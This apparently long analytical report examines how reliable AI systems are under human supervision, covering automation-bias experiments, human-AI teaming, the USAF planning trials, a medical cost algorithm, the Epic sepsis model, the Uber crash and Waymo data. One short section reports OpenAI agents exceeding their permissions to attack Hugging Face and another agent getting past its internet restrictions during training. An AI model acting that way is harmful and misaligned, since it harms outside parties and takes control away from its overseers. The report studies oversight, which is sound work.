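METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50 per cent horizon, since the 50 and 80 per cent trends are very similar. If so, reliability improves with capability, but slowly. If GPT-5's curve keeps its shape and shifts towards longer tasks as models improve, one doubling of the horizon would raise the agent's success rate on a task that takes a person 25 minutes from 80 to 88 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take nearly six doublings, and each further tenfold cut in failures would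 take about four more. With a doubling every four to seven months, 99 per cent is two to three and a half years away. Meeting the civil aviation target would then require many more tenfold cuts in failures. The 50 per cent horizon can therefore grow rapidly while models remain far less reliable than safety-critical tasks require.

How much this matters depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent is used beyond a trial. They also keep safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide a disaster that an agent causes once in a hundred runs.

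### From the test set to the road

The team most wants to know what share of the vehicle program's alarms will be right next month. Even a perfect laboratory measurement would not provide that figure, because it depends on how common military vehicles are in the traffic. If their number falls from 100 in 10,000 to 10, fewer than 2 per cent of the program's alarms will be right, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and repeating the laboratory test would give the same scores.

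The inputs can also change, as they did for a hospital sepsis-prediction model that was less accurate outside its developer's tests. The Department of Defense advises teams to keep comparing incoming data with the data used in training and testing, which may require recording equipment that isn't needed for any single mission. This comparison would reveal snow or a new camera, but not that army lorries had been lent to an aid agency, because that changes the correct label but not the images.

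Laboratory testers know the right answer to every question. On the road, operators check the alarms, but usually nobody rechecks a vehicle that the program has labelled "civilian", so misses go unnoticed. To look for them, the team could run the program for a time without forwarding its labels and have analysts check a random sample. In the example, 5 of 9,410 "civilian" labels are wrong. A random sample of 1,000 of these labels would contain about half an error on average, and more often than not none. To find ten errors, the analysts would typically have to check nearly 19,000 labels.

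## Experiments on people who supervise AI

Analysts who check the vehicle program's labels also make mistakes, and seeing a wrong label makes some of those mistakes more likely. Experimenters measure this by giving people a machine's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they notice the errors. The count gives an estimate of d, the share of errors a reviewer catches, which is used in the formula p(1 − d) to calculate how many errors remain after review.

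### Silence and wrong instructions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the research, describes the method. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the map and gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

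The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these six events, while students without it missed only 3 per cent. Missing an event because the aid is silent is called an error of omission. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and following such an instruction is called an error of commission. Students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them.

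The aid still raised the students' total score from about 84 correct responses to 89. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students who had it responded correctly to 83 and the others to 72. On the other 12, students with the aid got fewer than six right, while those without it got nearly all right. The aid prevented about eleven errors and caused about six, so it did more good than harm only if the errors it caused were less than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented.

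The participants in that experiment were students who pressed buttons for course credit, but airline pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), almost all of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

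People might follow a wrong instruction because they trust the computer more than the gauges, or because they don't check them. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students written scenarios in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each source was. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator had not checked the gauges, though choosing an engine in a written scenario is much easier than monitoring four displays at once.

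### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but the advice was right or wrong at random.

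People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the chance of a change was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of beginners' overconfidence. But their measure counts changes after good advice as well as bad, so it shows how willing people were to follow a machine rather than how often bad advice misled them. The participants had also identified only about 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, little better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

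In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of switching to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested, which the civilians largely ignored.

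Military training may explain the difference, but participants were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians had done the task three years earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, because every participant gave an answer before seeing any advice.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that they distrusted the machine far more often than they wrongly trusted it. This figure is doubtful because the paper describes the trials as ones in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, yet it counts 516 of them. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 524 easy rounds with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first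 answer, where a cadet who was already right had nothing to change. For the same reason, the 8 and 18 per cent cannot be converted directly into values of d.

### Radiologists with a false adviser

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives a more direct estimate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 46 per cent.

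The table applies these rates, and those of Skitka's students, to a system that errs in 5 per cent of cases.

| Reviewers and type of error | Errors caught (d) | Cases still wrong, p(1 − d) |
|---|---|---|
| Students, events the aid did not announce | 59% | 2.0% |
| Students, wrong instructions | 35% | 3.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, wrong suggestions | 20% | 4.0% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 3.8% |
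| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 2.7% |

If an agency assumed that its reviewers would catch 80 per cent of errors, leaving 1 per cent of cases wrong, it would be badly mistaken with any of these groups. The radiologists' figures probably overstate the effect of the advice a little, because they got one mammogram in five wrong even when the suggestions were correct.

Experience seems to help, but how much varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for swellings in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable without AI but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable with or without it. Each group made only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence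 that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography result is evidence that they are not.

Language models may be harder to supervise than these systems, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer sound more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### When the pair does worse than one of them

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by about 0.23.

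The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

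The formula p(1 − d) cannot produce a loss like the one on hotel reviews, because it leaves out the correct answers that a reviewer spoils. If f is the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, the share of wrong cases after review is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

For the hotel reviews, the AI's error rate was 27 per cent and the final error rate was 31 per cent. If people corrected a fifth of the AI's errors, they must also have changed about one in eight of its correct answers to wrong ones. For the bird images, the AI's error rate was also 27 per cent, but the final error rate was 10 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

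This is a reason to ask the drone program's operators questions they can answer more reliably than the program, such as whether an aid agency has borrowed the lorries, rather than have them review its classification of a blurred outline. Few researchers have tested such a division of labour. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their average result was positive but not statistically significant.

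The experiments varied so much that their overall average does not reliably predict the result for any one system. They also mostly measured accuracy or quality, which may not reflect how much harm each error does.

### How long a driver needs

Some supervisors have to notice that something is wrong and then take over the task. Driving researchers measure how long this takes by having an automated car, usually in a simulator, hand control back to its driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, in which drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device, looking at something other than the road, or facing their first takeover of the experiment. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning, and faster when the situation was urgent.

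The average takeover time is a poor basis for a design, because some drivers take much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume control of a simulated car at 70 miles an hour when there was no immediate danger. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 seconds to 25.7, long enough for the car to travel about 800 metres.

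In *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. If a car gives ten seconds' warning before a motorway exit, the driver may therefore have their hands on the wheel in time but still be weaving. The drone operator who has 20 seconds to reject a label before it goes to another unit doesn't have to steer, but does have to work out what is happening on the road.

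### The Air Force's battle plans

The most relevant military trials with recent AI are the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which software companies build planning tools in about two weeks and test them with military staff. After the first experiment, in 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In the second experiment, human staff and AI tools planned which weapons and aircraft to use against which targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all the AI plans would have worked. Their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force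 Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. It also mentions a case in which only 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and says one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes the contrast between the general's caution and the press release's enthusiasm.

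Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reviewing 6,000 solutions in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, and if 70 per cent were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. In practice a commander would look at only a few, so it matters a great deal how a person or program chooses them.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, the AI did much better than the people. Henley writes in the official report *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners' plans. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the people took about 19 minutes.

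The Air Force ran the programme and scored the plans itself. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) lists further reasons for caution, most of them from the colonel in charge. The organisers deliberately put the planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. One planner was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so that its software could read it. Writing such plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for real use. The simulation could not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in the second experiment, so organisers introduced its effects by hand. The 97 per cent is the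 score of the best of several tools, and picking the best one after the event tends to overstate its performance.

The trials compared plans but did not measure how often staff would notice that a plan belongs to the bad 3 per cent, which a commander who relies on such a tool needs to know. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found applies here, people who write valid plans only 48 per cent of the time may not be good at spotting bad ones. But checking a plan can be easier than writing one, and the planners would probably do better with familiar problems.

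Later trials have added little on this point so far. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a larger trial in May 2026, but the analysis is still under way. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a two-week event with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew, where researchers collected data on the operators' workload.

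### Remedies

To help reviewers, designers often show an explanation of the machine's advice or a confidence figure for it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average, though confidence figures that are good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones might do better. Warnings are not enough either. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

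Skitka tested several remedies together on 144 students, 48 of whom flew the simulator alone and 96 in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some were told that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some were taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared next to each instruction. Only the lesson about errors had a measurable effect, and it reduced only errors of commission. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, so d, the share of wrong instructions not followed, rose from 36 to 57 per cent. For a system that errs in 5 per cent of cases, this would reduce the remaining errors from 3.2 to 2.2 per cent of cases.

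The second crew member had no effect on either kind of error. Two people who each catch 80 per cent of errors independently would together miss only 4 per cent. But the pairs shared one screen, the "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to do, and people often make less effort when someone else shares the job. The result is therefore evidence against having two people watch the same display together. The experiment did not test two analysts who label the same vehicle separately, without seeing each other's answer or the program's.

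Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, perhaps only because careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

Delaying the AI's advice has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people an AI adviser for choosing healthier ingredients in meals. Some had to wait before the advice appeared, some had to commit to their own answer first, and some saw the advice only if they asked for it. Together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. However, people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, so if a unit adopted one, its operators might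 look for ways around it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also had to answer before seeing any advice, which may be one reason they followed wrong advice less often than the radiologists did, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

Planted errors keep reviewers used to finding something, which matters because people miss more of the things they search for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had experienced failures of an automated aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.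 The drone team could slip false labels into the operators' queue, provided that it removed them before they reached another unit. This would also give the team a running estimate of d, at least for the kinds of error it thought of planting.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that better training or procedures will fix the problem. Even an operator who has little trust in the program may miss a vehicle without a box, because the boxes draw attention to everything else on the road. Regularly having someone look at the video without boxes would be a better remedy for such errors.

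### An hour in the laboratory and a year on shift

Skitka's students worked for little over an hour, and the West Point cadets for a median of 12 minutes. The advice was also wrong far more often than it would be in a system fit for service. The radiologists received 12 wrong suggestions in 40, and about half the suggestions given to the people identifying aircraft were wrong. Experimenters need frequent errors to get results in an hour, but the high error rate probably makes their estimates of d too high. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid whose accuracy stayed very high than with one whose accuracy varied.

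A more accurate program could therefore leave more errors after review. In a hypothetical example, a program errs in 5 per cent of cases and its operators catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 1 per cent of cases remain wrong. An update then cuts the program's error rate to 2 per cent, but the operators, who now see few mistakes, catch only 40 per cent of them. The share of cases that remain wrong rises to 1.2 per cent. An hour-long experiment cannot show whether or when a real unit would reach that point.

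Fatigue and fear are also hard to study this way. The third DASH trial put planners under time pressure, but an hour of that is very different from a sixth consecutive night shift, and the planners were in no physical danger. Experiments on individuals also leave out orders from above. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's standing procedures require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from the operator's bias. The volunteers in these experiments also had no commander who reprimanded people for slowing the unit down.

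## Records, audits and accident reports from civil use

Records from hospitals and roads cover what hour-long laboratory studies leave out, such as months of routine use, management decisions, and a real risk of death for patients or pedestrians. They also contain facts that developers never gave the model. An auditor can use these facts to check whether the developers chose the right goal, which is impossible with a test on the model's own labels.

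### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems use an algorithm to choose which patients with complex illnesses to enrol in programmes that offer extra care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains that these programmes are meant for people who will need the most care, but the algorithms often predict who will cost the most. Cost is a convenient substitute because every bill is recorded.

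Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) by comparing its scores with medical records of how ill the patients were. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

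The algorithm predicted costs well, and Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs. But Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm treated low spending as a sign of good health. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites these figures.

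This is a validity failure in a fairly reliable system. The algorithm would have passed a test of its cost predictions, and more billing data would have made it better at predicting the wrong thing. Human review would not have helped much either. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. A doctor looking at one patient's score is also unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across thousands of patients.

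Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version of the algorithm that made fairer and more accurate predictions. Their audit covered one algorithm at one medical centre, and they warned that the results might not apply elsewhere. Algorithms of this type affect tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted how many of them missed out on care.

### A sepsis alarm in other people's hospitals

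Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software many of these hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from laboratory results, medication and other data. Predicting sepsis was a sensible goal, and the question was how well the model did it.

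Epic's documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC here measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured 0.63. At the usual alert threshold, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* repeats these two figures. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them, missed 44, and raised about 160 false alarms.

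Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, so the 2021 figures no longer describe the current product. But accuracy varied a good deal between institutions, and staff still received many alerts, most of them false.

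Part of the disagreement about such models arises because some testers count whole hospital stays and others count single predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each stay is judged as a whole, but 0.62 when each of the model's many predictions during a stay is judged separately. The share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5 per cent to about 4 per cent, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The figures for whole stays help a hospital decide whether the model can find the right patients. The figures for single predictions are closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, and a nurse who gets so many false alerts will probably start to ignore them.

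The multicentre study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence some of the alerts. Local testing is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent, yet hospitals commonly adopt such tools without it. Silencing alerts is riskier, because a rule that removes repeated false alarms may also remove a true one.

### The Uber crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the most detailed public account of people losing control of an AI system on the road. It reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera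 that faced the safety driver.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
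| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down; looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

The software detected that something was there for more than four seconds, but it never classified the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Both were design faults, and the sensors worked normally.

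Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and left any further action to the driver. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it detected the emergency would have cut this to about 17 mph, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force.

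Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving the car, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with its emergency braking on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

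That left the safety driver as the main protection. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, far less time than drivers needed in the takeover experiments. However, the NTSB found that the driver had a clear view of the woman from the moment the software detected her, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

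The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The order has limited significance because the agency does not assign legal blame and most of its findings concern the organisation. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars a few months before the crash. Its cameras could show whether drivers were watching the road, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. It also had no dedicated safety manager. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, so the task had become routine.

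Uber's earlier records gave little warning. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. Anyone who counted collisions would have concluded that other drivers were the main problem.

After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay, changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere, and kept Volvo's braking system switched on. It also put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time. According to Uber's simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is good evidence that Uber fixed this failure, but investigating one crash is not enough to estimate how many others the design would have caused.

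### AI agents outside their authorised scope

People can also lose control of software that does not operate a vehicle. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test exceeded their permissions and attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents, but according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they were probably responsible.

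OpenAI strengthened its internal controls and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. But in September another agent got past its restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

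### Taxis without a driver

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its record is the strongest evidence so far that an AI system can do a dangerous job reliably without a driver. Waymo's own latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It compares the taxis' crashes, regardless of fault, with estimates for human drivers covering the same distance on ordinary streets in the same areas.

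| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo has an interest in the result, although it publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, provides a more independent check. The researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than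 the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 60 to 75 per cent, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The study still relies on Waymo for the mileage and on the researchers' judgement of which crashes to count.

Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's taxis have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the period they studied. At the human rate in the same places, about one would be expected over 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the same rate gives about six. If the taxis had only three, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still do at least that well by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test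 for a difference in deaths and does not report them separately.

Data from more miles of driving has already settled some questions. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, so its rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to more than three times it. Waymo's newer figures show 9 cyclist crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 65.

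Driverless cars also differ from human drivers in the kinds of crash they have. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from all the companies that run driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's taxis 40 per cent less often than they did human drivers, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance. This counts against the worry that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to run into them.

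A driverless Waymo taxi can request information from a remote worker in an unusual situation, so the crash figures reflect the performance of the taxis together with that human support.

### Doctors who got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI to mark suspicious spots on the video. In a study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors performed without the AI once they were used to it.

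The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

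The doctors may have lost some of their skill or come to expect the machine to do the looking. Either would matter for human control, because a person who takes over when the AI fails has to do the job well without it. Operators who take over watching the road from the drone program in fog could have the same problem if they spent every clear day looking only at the boxes it draws.

The result could also have another cause. The study had no group of centres that carried on without AI, so it cannot rule out a difference in the patients, the season or an existing trend. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution about the result. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, had a more encouraging finding: beginners who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. However,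 they studied only six doctors, and learning a skill with help is different from keeping an existing one. The Polish result is best treated as a warning that hospitals should check with a proper comparison group.

Randomised trials led doctors to expect higher detection rates with AI in colonoscopy, but more recent studies of everyday use have questioned this, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

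### Where field records can mislead

Companies choose where to use their systems. During the period Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's driverless taxis stayed off motorways, and the cities where it now operates get hardly any snow. Nearly half of the taxis' crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Many of the taxis were also empty. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures somebody. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy show a similar reduction. This is a fair answer to the point about empty taxis, but it does not address the difference in roads.

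The choice of comparison group can matter even more. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis drive. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. The taxis' rate in the city, 0.67, is 90 per cent below the first figure but only about 47 per cent below the second. The second comparison is rough because the years and definitions differ, but the taxis have the lower rate in both. Both groups of human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so neither comparison shows how the taxis would do against a sober, attentive driver.

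Reporting is selective as well. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 159 crashes that the researchers thought police might have heard about, 50 of them involving Waymo's former rival Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Without that data, nobody can say whether Cruise's crash rate was better or worse than a human driver's. Using mileage from a different area than the incidents can distort the rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million miles by dividing incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone.

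The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. Some of these errors may be the model's own, but the way the companies described the crashes probably contributed too. An airbag deployed in 112 crashes, and at least 20 of the descriptions of those crashes did not mention it.

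The software also changes while the record grows. In the figures from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, which could reflect better software, different roads or chance. Waymo combines all its software versions in its main comparison because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. This can hide a bad update. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 5 million miles before anyone withdrew it, it would cause three or four extra crashes and raise the total from about 183 to 186, a change nobody would notice in the overall rate. Waymo therefore relies on tests and a safety case to approve each new version, and the road record can only show later whether that approval was right.

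## Investigations of military incidents

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. Armed forces rarely publish how often they use a weapon, and they usually investigate their own accidents. But an inquiry with recordings, wreckage and witnesses can reconstruct a single failure in far more detail than crash statistics provide. The two best-documented cases, from 1988 and 2003, involve ordinary software rather than learned models. They are relevant to AI because the crews had to decide, within minutes, how to interpret a computer's data about an aircraft they could not see.

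### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

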